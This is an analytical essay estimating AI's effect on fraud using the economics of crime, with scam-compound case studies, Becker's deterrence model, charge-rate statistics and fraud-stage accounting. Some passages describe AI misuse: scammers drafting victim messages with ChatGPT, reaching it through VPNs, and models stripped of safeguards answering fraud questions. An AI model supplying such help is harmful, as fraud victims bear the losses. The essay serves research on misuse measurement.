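# Estimating how much AI assistance increases fraud, using the economics of crime

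## What it means to say that AI increases fraud

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, offenders have used generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to write to victims, translate their replies, forge documents and imitate faces and voices. It is harder to establish how much extra fraud results. The economics of crime, which studies how offenders respond to costs, gains and risks, can be used to estimate this by working out what AI changes for offenders and then how much more money they steal as a result.

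### One scam, three questions

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The network used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which directed the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human operators pressed each man for a series of growing payments, using ChatGPT to draft and translate their messages. The network also used ChatGPT to analyse its accounts and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff.

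The network used AI at almost every stage of the scam. This probably made the scam cheaper to run, since a chatbot and a translator save hours of work, though OpenAI gives no figure for the saving. Nobody knows whether the network stole more money than it would have without AI. The operators' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. Even a verified figure would only show what the network took with AI, not what it would have taken without it. OpenAI's investigators thought that targeted social media advertising was a key driver of engagement, and scammers can buy such advertising without using a chatbot.

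Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. But insiders also said cost was the main barrier to fully automating the conversations, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model's output. So AI use was universal in that sample, but the savings were partial, and the interviews do not settle whether victims lost more.

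### Uplift and AI-involved fraud

Uplift is the increase in fraud, or in one component of it, that access to AI causes. AI-involved fraud is fraud in which offenders used AI at some stage, whether or not it would have happened anyway. Suppose a gang would steal $10 million a year without AI but steals $11 million by running every conversation through a chatbot. Its AI-involved fraud is $11 million, and the uplift is $1 million.

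Official statistics count fraud that involved AI, whether or not AI caused it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites the FBI's 2025 figure of about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that refer to AI, with losses of $632 million. This figure includes victims whom the same offenders might have defrauded with a human-written script. It leaves out victims who never noticed the AI and those who never complained. Embarrassment keeps some people from reporting, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The count could therefore be well above the true uplift or below it.

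"Uplift" has other meanings in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several: any gain in human performance from AI, a gain in the abilities of people who mean harm, and, in some OpenAI documents, a change in performance from one model version to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* refers to measuring a model's ability to "uplift criminal activity", which researchers can test without observing any crime.

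The same guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it presumes that the effect is an increase. This objection is fair, so uplift should be allowed to be zero or negative. A negative value is plausible. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This does not show that ChatGPT reduces fraud on balance, because it compares numbers of uses rather than dollars lost. But an estimator does have to say whether the comparison removes AI access for offenders alone or for victims and banks as well.

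### Four factors

For any one type of fraud, the money stolen in a year is the product of four numbers:

**annual loss = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate × take**

An attempt is one approach to one potential victim. The success rate is the share of attempts that end with the offender receiving money. The take is the money from one successful attempt, before the offender's expenses. The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds by definition, however people behave. "Offender" can mean a single worker or a whole scam company, provided the estimator counts attempts for the same unit. Published risk models use much the same product. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to cyberattacks.

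AI can change more than one factor at once. A Burmese man who was forced to run romance scams in a compound told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of targets at once and made victims trust him more (Insurance Journal, *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, 2025). If he is right, ChatGPT increased both the number of attempts and the success rate.

Experiments usually measure only part of one factor. Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long trial with 22 volunteers, each of whom chatted with a human and, unknowingly, with an AI. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human asked. The identity shows why we can't treat a ratio like this as a multiplier on losses. The following numbers are invented, and in the last three rows AI has doubled the success rate.

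| Case | Offenders | Attempts per offender | Success rate | Take | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Nothing else moves | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Senior staff run out of time | 100 | 600 | 0.2% | $4,500 | $540,000 |
| Newcomers join | 160 | 1,000 | 0.2% | $5,000 | $1,600,000 |

The case with overstretched senior staff is based on how real scam compounds divide their work. In one operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, low-level workers made up 87% of the staff. They contacted victims and built trust, then passed them to senior specialists who extracted the money. If those specialists can handle only 120 victims a year, better chat soon brings them as many as they can handle, and the operation has less reason to keep approaching so many people. If AI also helps win over some people with less to lose,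 the average amount taken per victim falls, and total losses rise by 8%. In the newcomers' case, better returns draw more people into the business, and losses more than triple. An experiment that measured only the success rate would find the same doubling in every case.

### Which world without AI?

"The same world without that access" can mean at least three different worlds, each of which suits a different decision.

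The broadest comparison is between the world as it is and a world with no generative AI. It helps governments, police forces and banks decide how much to spend on countering AI-enabled fraud as a whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this kind of baseline, in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Nobody can observe 2026 without generative AI, so researchers have to estimate how much fraud there would have been. They can't simply use the 2022 level, because fraud would have changed since then anyway.

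A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a narrower comparison, between the harm done with the models already available and the harm done once the new one is added. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this added harm "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which is about models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. They examined seven studies of misuse, including some on targeted phishing and voice-cloning scams, and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a new model's marginal risk is minimal if it only provides what is already cheap and easy to get.

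That reasoning is inadequate if developers use it alone. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so total fraud can climb while every step looks harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Twenty releases that each add 3% to fraud losses would together raise them by about 81%, so someone still needs to compare losses with what they would be without AI.

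The remaining comparison is between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. Safeguards are an AI provider's measures against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring or account bans. The comparison can help a company decide how much to spend on safeguards and whether to publish weights from which users can strip them. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) come closest to making this comparison in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They asked fourteen models sequences of questions about committing fraud. Other developers had altered two of the models to remove their safeguards. Across all fourteen models, 5.6% of responses contained material ready for use in a fraud, or something more advanced. For the two altered models, the share was 22.5%.

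Those percentages come from grading answers, though, and the altered models differ from the safeguarded ones in more than one way. A refusal also prevents a loss only if the offender can't get the same help another way. Of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues, 30 described instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. People who already work around one barrier may well try another model when the first refuses.

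AI companies do not always specify in their policies which comparison they intend. Anterola and colleagues looked at the thresholds at which these companies say a model's cyberattack abilities call for extra protection. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's two thresholds specify no counterfactual.

### Types of fraud

The size of each factor varies by type of fraud. In a romance scam, the offender poses as a partner and asks for money. In an investment scam, the offender sells a stake in something that does not exist. The "romance-baiting" that Gressel and colleagues studied combines the two. Executive impersonation, or CEO fraud, means posing as a company's boss to get an employee to transfer money. Identity theft means using someone's personal data to open or take over accounts in their name. Card fraud means using another person's payment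 card, or its details, to buy goods or withdraw cash.

A romance scam takes weeks of conversation, and a chatbot can supply most of it. The same chatbot helps much less with card fraud, which often involves no conversation with the victim. A single uplift figure for "fraud" would therefore average over very different cases. One organisation can also commit several types of fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at the same time. An organisation like that can move its staff to whichever scheme AI has helped most.

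### Punishment and friction

Deterrence, in the strict sense, means that people refrain from crime because they fear that the authorities might catch and punish them. It looks weak here. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators of romance-baiting scams. At that rate, a five-year prison sentence works out to an average of less than a day per perpetrator. Some operators do think about the law; OpenAI's investigators saw workers at a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, ask ChatGPT about the penalties for online scamming. But many of the people typing the messages are captives, so deterrence would have to work on their bosses. One captive told Reuters that bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons.

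In the economics of crime, an offender or the head of a syndicate weighs the likely take against the risk of punishment, but also against wages, tools, the chance of failure, the income from other work and the cost of cash-out (moving stolen money to where the offender can spend it). AI can change several of these without changing the risk of prison.

People trying to prevent fraud can use situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting so that offending takes more effort, carries more risk or pays less. Much of it works by adding friction, meaning any extra time, effort, expense or failure that makes an attempt harder to complete. A bank adds friction when it delays a suspicious transfer, and an AI company adds friction when it closes an account.

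Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, describe a possible case of friction reducing crime. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or payment details), saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away web domains. If that is right, losing a free supply of web addresses reduced phishing when fear of prison had not. The usual worry about such measures is displacement, where the blocked crime moves to another target, method, place or tool. OpenAI reports that large scam centres often respond to disruption by changing some of their behaviour and starting again.

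### What capability tests leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use the phishing figures as part of a broader objection to how researchers assess AI misuse. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been able to write a fluent phishing email since late 2022. They suggest that writing the email may never have been what limited phishing. They also allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tool, and the later interviews from the compounds give this explanation some support, at least for scams that depend on long conversations.

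They mainly argue that a test of what a model can do says little about whether criminals will use it, or what happens if they do. Adoption depends on whether the tool cuts costs, lets one operation reach many more victims, makes it easier for unskilled people to start, and helps to get past existing defences. They applied this argument to their own test of 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might put to a chatbot. Three leading models of 2024 complied with about 90% of the questions and answered roughly half correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as only moderate, because this kind of help neither scaled up an operation much nor let a complete novice carry out an attack. Today's models would score far higher, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the scores.

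Most capability tests give evidence about the success rate in the identity, or about one step towards it. Cost and scale mainly affect the number of attempts per offender, and barriers to entry affect the number of offenders. Even a test aimed at one factor can measure the wrong thing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the security researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers make some emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. A more convincing email may work less well for these scammers.

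None of this shows that uplift is small. Mai and colleagues concluded that current models give relatively minimal uplift through the information they provide, unless the user makes a great effort to get round the safeguards. But the compound workers routinely used ChatGPT for translation, better phrasing and draft replies. These requests look innocent, and a test of criminal advice would largely miss their value. Tests can also miss savings in cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda quote an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both could do. A model that persuaded people as well as a human scammer would show no gain in a persuasion trial, but at a thirtieth of the wage it could still multiply the number of attempts, except where forced labour costs even less, as in the compounds.

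## How a would-be fraudster's costs, gains and risks enter the estimate

The four-factor identity can't predict how many offenders there will be, or how many attempts they will make, once AI makes fraud cheaper or more effective. Predicting this requires a model of how people decide whether to commit crimes. Economists usually start from the model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968).

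### Becker's model

Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than any other use of the same time and resources. Utility is how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this model, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else and offend because their costs and benefits differ.

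The number of offences a person commits then depends on the probability of conviction per offence (p), the punishment converted into money (f), and a catch-all term for everything else, such as legal income, income from other crimes and willingness to break the law. If Y is the gain from the offence and U is the person's utility, then

**expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)**

The offender always gets the gain, and with probability p also receives the penalty f. Raising p or f lowers the offender's expected utility, so offences fall. Becker noted that practically all theories of crime agree on the direction of this effect, though its size might be substantial or negligible.

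A 1% chance of a $50,000 penalty and a 2% chance of a $25,000 penalty both cost an offender $500 on average, so someone indifferent to risk would treat them alike. People with experience of the courts commonly held that the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. In Becker's model, this can only be true if offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. A more ordinary explanation is impatience. Someone who cares little about the distant future will give little weight to the tenth year of a prison sentence.

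### Profit from one attempt

For fraud, it is simplest to ignore attitudes to risk and treat the offender as caring about average profit. The model then becomes

**expected profit per attempt = success rate × take − cost − punishment risk × penalty**

The success rate covers all attempts, including those that a bank or spam filter stops, so an estimator who has measured it this way must not subtract blocking again. Cost includes wages, software, victims' contact details and cash-out. Money mules often work for a cut of the take, and in that case part of the cost rises with every success. The offender's own time is left out of cost, because it enters through a second condition. A person goes into fraud if

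**attempts per year × expected profit per attempt > what the person could earn otherwise**

The amount people would need above their legal wage to commit fraud ranges from nothing to a great deal. The simplest way to account for this reluctance is to add the extra amount to the right-hand side and call the total the person's threshold.

A hypothetical fraudster makes 10,000 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of bringing in $5,000, so it brings in $5 on average, and it costs $3.50. Each attempt also carries a one-in-a-million risk of a punishment the fraudster would pay $100,000 to avoid, which is an expected penalty of 10 cents. That leaves a profit of $1.40 per attempt, or $14,000 a year. The table shows the effect of changing each term by 10% in the fraudster's favour.

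| Change | New profit per attempt | Rise in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate or take up 10% | $1.90 | 36% |
| Cost down 10% | $1.75 | 25% |
| Punishment risk or penalty down 10% | $1.41 | 0.7% |

A small percentage change in any term changes profit by that percentage times the ratio of the term to profit. Changing the punishment has little effect on profit because 10 cents is small compared with $1.40.

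### How many people are near the point of indifference

More profit brings in new offenders only if some people were close to joining. In the example, the 10% cost cut raises annual profit from $14,000 to $17,500. The people who now enter are those with thresholds between the two figures, so

**new offenders ≈ rise in annual profit × number of people per dollar of threshold in that range**

If 10,000 people could plausibly take up this fraud and their thresholds are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, 1,400 of them are already offenders and the cost cut adds another 350, a rise of 25%. If instead the same 1,400 are offending but a further 2,000 people have thresholds of about $15,000, because that is what local jobs pay, the same cut more than doubles the number of offenders. If nobody has a threshold between $14,000 and $17,500, the cut adds no offenders.

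No test of a chatbot can reveal how many people are in that range, but evidence on jobs and crime suggests that some are. *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of economic research by Chalfin and McCrary (2017), found considerable evidence that crime responds to attractive legal work. That finding is about crime in general, though, and the people whom a better warehouse job keeps out of burglary may not be the people who would run an investment scam.

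AI can also lead existing offenders to attempt more fraud, depending on what it saves them. If each attempt takes less time or money, they have reason to approach people who previously weren't worth the trouble. If AI only saves time or money on setting up, such as learning a language or designing a fake trading website, newcomers gain a great deal, but established fraudsters have already done this and gain no reason to make more attempts.

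Many offenders presumably stick with the routine they know rather than constantly recalculating their prospects. Becker's model doesn't require perfect knowledge or instant calculation, but habit slows the response to a new tool. An estimate should therefore specify a period, because uplift in the first year after a tool appears could be much smaller than in the fifth, even if the tool never improves.

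### Why the share of costs matters

AI developers and security researchers often describe a saving as a percentage of cost. That percentage means little unless the reader also knows what share of revenue went on costs before AI. In the following cases, revenue is 100, AI cuts costs by 90%, and punishment is ignored.

| Cost before | Profit before | Cost after | Profit after | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
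| 10 | 90 | 1 | 99 | up 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 95 | up 90% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 91 | about ninefold |

The percentage rise in profit equals the percentage cut in cost multiplied by cost ÷ (revenue − cost). This multiplier is about 0.11 in the top row and 9 in the bottom row. The same technology could therefore greatly increase the profit from a labour-intensive scam with thin margins but barely change the profit from a fraud that already cost almost nothing to commit.

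The cut has to be measured against total cost. If chatting with victims makes up a fifth of a scam's costs and AI removes 90% of that fifth, total cost falls by 18%. Profit would still rise from 10 to about 26 in the bottom row, but by only 2% in the top row.

Accounts from inside fraud businesses are scarce, so an estimator will rarely know the cost share. Becker argues in a footnote, on theoretical grounds, that if theft or fraud is a competitive industry, the offenders' time, capital, prospective time in prison and compensation for risk add up to roughly what the victims lose. Once the offender's own time is counted, costs would then absorb nearly all of the revenue, because a larger profit would attract more offenders until it shrank.

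This puts a competitive fraud near the bottom row of the table, but it also means that the ninefold profit can't last. Newcomers arrive, the easiest victims run out, the public grows wary, and revenue per attempt falls until it only just covers the cost again. The long-run effect on losses depends on how steeply revenue per attempt falls as attempts increase. Suppose AI halves the cost of an attempt, so that entry continues until revenue per attempt has also halved. If that happens once attempts have doubled, victims lose the same total as before. Total losses double if attempts have to quadruple first. An estimate of the extra fraud caused by a cost saving is likely to be too high if it doesn't include a figure for these falling returns.

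Some kinds of fraud are hard to enter, however. A syndicate with a reliable cash-out network and friends in the local police has advantages that newcomers can't easily copy, so it can keep its profits well above its costs. For such a syndicate, cheaper text may mainly increase the owners' profits rather than the number of victims.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

Research on deterrence distinguishes the certainty of punishment from its severity. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reviewed studies of police forces hiring more officers or deploying existing ones differently. These studies consistently find that police deter crime. Studies of lengthening already long prison sentences find at most a modest deterrent effect. Chalfin and McCrary likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

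In reviews of the research, Chalfin and McCrary called the evidence for deterrence mixed, while Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, wrote of "overwhelming evidence of substantial deterrent effects". Deterrence is hard to measure partly because simple comparisons mislead. For example, cities hire police when crime is high, which can make it look as though police cause crime.

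In a separate study of medium and large US cities between 1960 and 2010, Chalfin and McCrary argued that inaccurate counts of police officers are a bigger problem than this. Random errors in the counts make the effect of police look smaller than it is. After correcting for them, they estimated an elasticity of crime with respect to police of roughly −0.5, meaning that 10% more police goes with about 5% less crime, with each crime weighted by its cost to society. The effect was stronger for violent crime than for property crime. Police also reduce crime by taking offenders off the street, so deterrence explains only part of the effect.

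In Florida, people move from juvenile to harsher adult courts when they turn 18, which provides a good test of how much the severity of punishment deters crime. The time they can expect to spend in detention after an arrest rises by about 230%, but their probability of offending falls by only about 2%. This implies an elasticity of offending with respect to expected detention of around −0.01. Teenagers may be unusually impatient or unsure of the penalties they face, so older people considering fraud could respond more strongly.

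Using −0.5 in a fraud estimate would be a mistake because it measures the response to police numbers rather than to punishment risk, and police don't patrol messaging apps. The model also explains why elasticities transfer poorly from one setting to another. A given percentage change in punishment risk matters in proportion to the expected penalty, so where that penalty is tiny, the elasticity of fraud with respect to punishment risk should be tiny too. In the invented example, a 1% change in the risk changed profit by 0.07%.

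### How rarely fraud leads to a charge

Official figures for England and Wales show roughly how small a fraudster's risk of being charged is. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025) counts 1,225,778 recorded fraud offences in the year to March 2025. In the same year, 5,530 fraud offences led to a charge or summons, about one for every 220 recorded. The two counts don't refer to the same cases, since fraud investigations can take years, but the ratio gives the right order of magnitude. Excluding fraud and computer misuse, 6.3% of the crimes with a victim recorded that year had led to a charge or summons by the end of it. These are still the latest fraud figures, because *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves fraud out while the police move to a new reporting system.

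Recorded fraud is only part of the total, because many victims never report. The national statistics agency, ONS, estimates from a household survey that individuals experienced about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. Charges equal about 0.13% of that number, or one for every 760 frauds, and not every charge leads to a conviction. The charge rate could be slightly too low, because some agencies that investigate fraud don't have to report their results to the Home Office. It could also be too high, because the charges include fraud against businesses and the survey doesn't.

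The Home Office gives several reasons for the low numbers. Offenders often work in gangs, from abroad and anonymously, and leave little of the tangible evidence that investigators rely on, such as CCTV footage. The national fraud bureau passes a report to a police force only when there is a viable lead, and in that year it passed on about 4% of recorded frauds.

The model uses the risk per attempt, which is lower still. If one attempt in a thousand results in a fraud that the survey would count, a 0.13% charge rate means 1.3 charges per million attempts, close to the one in a million assumed earlier. A fraudster who makes 10,000 attempts a year would have about a 1% annual risk of being charged, or less if the police link many offences to the same suspect.

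When the expected punishment is this small, AI can't benefit offenders much by helping them avoid it. In the invented example, abolishing punishment would add 10 cents to the profit on each attempt, the same as cutting costs by 3%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how AI changes offenders' costs and success rate, including how many attempts get past blocking by banks and platforms.

The limit applies only to reductions in punishment risk. AI use might raise the risk, since a company that hosts a chatbot can keep records of what scammers typed. Some kinds of fraud also carry a higher risk of punishment than the national average. A person who presents a forged passport at a bank counter runs a real chance of arrest, and AI could lower that risk considerably by letting them apply online with a synthetic face. Such cases seem to be a small part of the total, though. According to the ONS,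 79% of frauds involved no contact between offender and victim, and only 9% of the rest began in person.

### What offenders believe about the risk

NSI (2024), a review of research on deterrence, found that perceived and actual risk often differ greatly and that perceived risk has the most influence on behaviour. This weakens the argument that AI can have little effect on fraud by changing the expected punishment. Suppose our fraudster wrongly believes that the risk of punishment is ten times its true level, and so expects a penalty of $1 and a profit of 50 cents per attempt. If a cloned voice and a synthetic face convince the fraudster that nobody could trace the call, the expected profit triples to $1.50, although the true risk hasn't changed. The effect is the same if the fraudster knows the true risk but dreads prison ten times as much as assumed.

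Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) gives a related argument from Durlauf and Nagin that, because people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, even a small change in the perceived risk of detection could have a large effect on behaviour when that risk is very low. This is a theoretical possibility, not a measured effect on fraud. It is most plausible for beginners, because people who have defrauded hundreds of victims without hearing from the police have had plenty of opportunity to correct an exaggerated fear. If AI increases fraud by lowering perceived risk, it probably does so mostly by adding offenders. An uplift study could cheaply test whether AI lowers perceived risk by asking people, with and without AI tools, how likely they think the police are to catch a fraudster.

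### Deterrence online

There is some direct evidence that the law deters online offenders, but it comes from a crime other than fraud. In *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang studied distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Their sample covered attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, while countries were bringing the Convention on Cybercrime into force at different times. This 2001 treaty commits its members to outlaw computer crimes and help each other investigate them. Enforcing it reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. The researchers found no similar effect in countries that enforced the treaty but opted out of international cooperation.

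That contrast suggests that attackers respond much more to a credible prospect of investigation across borders than to a new law. At least some of them do pay attention to the law. Hui and colleagues quote a hacker forum user who advises others never to hack without knowing the laws. In *Cyber Attacks*, an earlier study of 62 countries, Wang and Kim (2009) found that joining the treaty reduced attacks originating from a country by about 16% to 25%.

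Both results could partly reflect other improvements, since governments that join a cybercrime treaty may be investing in network security anyway. HKUST (2017), the university where Hui works, reported that the treaty pushed attacks towards countries that had not signed it, so attacks fell less worldwide than among members. Unlike denial-of-service attackers, fraudsters have to move stolen money, which leaves a trail for investigators but also gives fraudsters a reason to base themselves in places where nobody will pursue them.

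These studies suggest that the risk of punishment for online fraud is low but can change. A treaty or a series of police raids during the study period could reduce fraud while AI was increasing it, and a before-and-after comparison would then understate the AI uplift.

### When a boss makes the decision

Becker's model assumes that offenders choose freely among ways of making a living. Because captives in a scam compound cannot choose, every term in the profit formula must refer to their boss. The cost of labour is what the boss spends on recruiting, housing and guarding a worker. The punishment risk is the boss's own, which may be lower than that of the workers and money mules whom the police can reach more easily. The alternative earnings are what the compound could earn from other activities, such as illegal gambling.

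Replacing a captive worker with a chatbot saves the boss only the captive's upkeep, rather than a wage. This helps explain why the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation. An estimator who values the saved hours at a market wage will overstate the incentive to automate scam compounds. That incentive could appear quite suddenly if the price of running a model falls below the cost of keeping a captive.

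Where a handful of syndicates run most of a given fraud, the number of offenders in the four-factor identity may stay fixed for years, without the smooth inflow of newcomers described above. The number to estimate is then how many attempts each syndicate makes. Suppose AI lets 100 workers hold twice as many conversations. The boss can double the number of attempts, or keep it the same with 50 workers. If the senior staff have no time for more victims, cutting the workforce pays better, and the whole gain goes into profit while victims lose no more than before.

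In other respects, the assumption of rational calculation fits organisations better than individuals. A lone fraudster may give up after months of bad luck, whereas a compound running thousands of conversations has a fairly steady income and can compare scripts. The Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to analyse its accounts already tracked much of what the profit formula requires.

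## Breaking a fraud into stages and finding the one that limits it

The profit formula has one figure for the cost of an attempt and one for its success rate. AI changes narrower things, such as the time it takes to write a message or translate a reply. To work out how much a cheaper message changes the cost of a whole fraud, an estimator has to divide the fraud into stages. Criminologists call a step-by-step account of an offence a crime script.

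### The stages of a fraud

Six stages are enough for the accounting.

| Stage | What the offender does | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Chooses a scheme and finds staff, premises and equipment | Number of schemes |
| Finding targets | Gets contact details or attracts people with advertisements | Number of people approached |
| False identity | Creates a fictitious person, company or website | Number of identities, each good for many attempts |
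| Contact and persuasion | Talks to targets until they agree to pay or drop out | Number and length of conversations |
| Payment | Gets the money out of the victim's account | Number of victims |
| Cash-out | Moves the money to where it can be spent | Amount stolen |

Some frauds skip a stage. A thief who uses a stolen card number, for example, may never have to persuade the cardholder of anything.

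Researchers divide fraud into stages differently. Gressel and colleagues split romance-baiting into Hook (mass first contact, then filtering), Line (weeks or months of building trust) and Sinker (getting the victim to invest, then taking the money). Mai and colleagues checked a six-stage script with law enforcement experts: planning, gathering information on targets, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. The script suits their purpose of testing what chatbots tell would-be fraudsters, but it has no separate stage for cash-out. An estimate of losses needs one because cash-out may limit the total.

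Each stage has a cost, a pass rate (the share of targets who get through it) and a capacity (the number of targets it can handle in a year). Costs add up across the stages, pass rates multiply, and the lowest capacity limits the whole fraud. So the effect of making conversation "ten times better" depends on whether AI has improved its cost, pass rate or capacity.

### Adding up the costs

Suppose conversation makes up 80% of a scam's labour cost and AI makes it ten times cheaper. Out of every $100 the offender used to spend on labour, $20 went on other work and stays the same, while the $80 for conversation falls to $8. Total labour cost falls to 28% of its former level, not to 10%. If conversation's share of the cost is s and AI makes it k times cheaper, then

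**new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − s) + s ÷ k**

After the first tenfold price cut, the other stages already account for 71% of the remaining cost. A second tenfold cut would save only another $7.20, and even free conversation would leave the $20 spent on those stages. Estimates of the cost of fraud based on the falling price of AI models will therefore soon be far too low, unless AI also takes over the other stages.

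The share s is hard to find. Gressel and colleagues' figure of 87% for contact and trust-building is a share of staff, not of money. If everyone in that operation cost the same, a tenfold saving on conversation would cut the labour bill to about 22% of its original size. But the other 13% of staff included senior operators, managers, money launderers and technical staff, who presumably cost more than captive low-level workers. If they cost five times as much each, conversation would make up only 57% of the labour bill, and the same saving would cut the bill to 48%.

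Some stages cost so little that AI can hardly save anything on them. A trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a ready-made copy of a fake investment website sold for a little over $200, which is about 20 cents per victim if the site is used on a thousand people. An AI that builds such a site for free might help a beginner, but it would make little difference to a compound with hundreds of staff.

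### Multiplying the pass rates

A stage that costs almost nothing can still have a large effect on the success rate. If AI doubles the share of targets who get through one stage, and the other pass rates stay the same, the number of victims doubles.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the pass rates of a bulk email campaign. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of the messages it was already sending so that they led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy counted visitors and returned an error when anyone tried to pay.

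| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.27% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, but hiring someone to send that much spam would have cost over $25,000 at the market price of just under $80 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided paying that price. They estimated that the whole network could earn about $3.5 million a year from the campaign, before the pharmacy took its share. So even though contacting people was extremely cheap, it was profitable only for those who could do it below the market price.

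Better wording could have improved some of these pass rates but not others. Mail providers reject much spam because of the computer that sends it, whatever the email says, and 81% of the hijacked computers that reported back to Storm were on a widely used blacklist. Better wording might have brought in more visitors, since only about one accepted email in 7,900 led to a visit, though many of those emails went unread in junk folders.

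The success rate also depends on what the email asks for. Shortly before the pharmacy measurements began, Storm sent 83.7 million messages inviting people to download a program for viewing an electronic postcard. The program was actually malware, which the researchers replaced with a harmless file. That file ran on 316 computers, a success rate about 47 times that of the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their rates in any other context, and the pharmacy's customers were trying to buy something. The figures are better evidence of how a campaign can survive on tiny pass rates than of what those rates would be for a scam.

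The pass rates also depend on each other. An email that draws twice as many visitors may draw less interested people, a smaller share of whom buy. If one experiment shows that AI doubles the response to a first message and another shows that it doubles the share of respondents who pay, the combined effect may be well short of fourfold, because the second experiment probably didn't include the extra people the better message brought in.

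### When one stage is in short supply

Suppose a gang can persuade 1,000 victims a year but can move the money from only 300 of them. Doubling the number it persuades adds no thefts, while a 10% increase in cash-out capacity adds 30. The elasticity of completed thefts is therefore zero with respect to persuasion and one with respect to cash-out capacity.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that a thief with a stolen US bank password can see the money but can't easily keep it. US law requires banks to refund customers for transfers they didn't authorise, so banks make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. Thieves usually get around this with a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money in their own account and passes it on in a form that nobody can reverse.

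In their example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing, the thief gains $8,100, and the mule loses $8,100. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss. Because the mule's account is soon useless, each theft uses up some of the supply of mules.

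Stolen passwords were much more plentiful than mules. Researchers who observed one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen bank passwords, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handled a single transfer. The criminals running this one network would therefore have needed around 300,000 mules a year to use all the passwords. Florêncio and Herley also quote a 2010 estimate by the technology company Cisco that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one that mules could handle.

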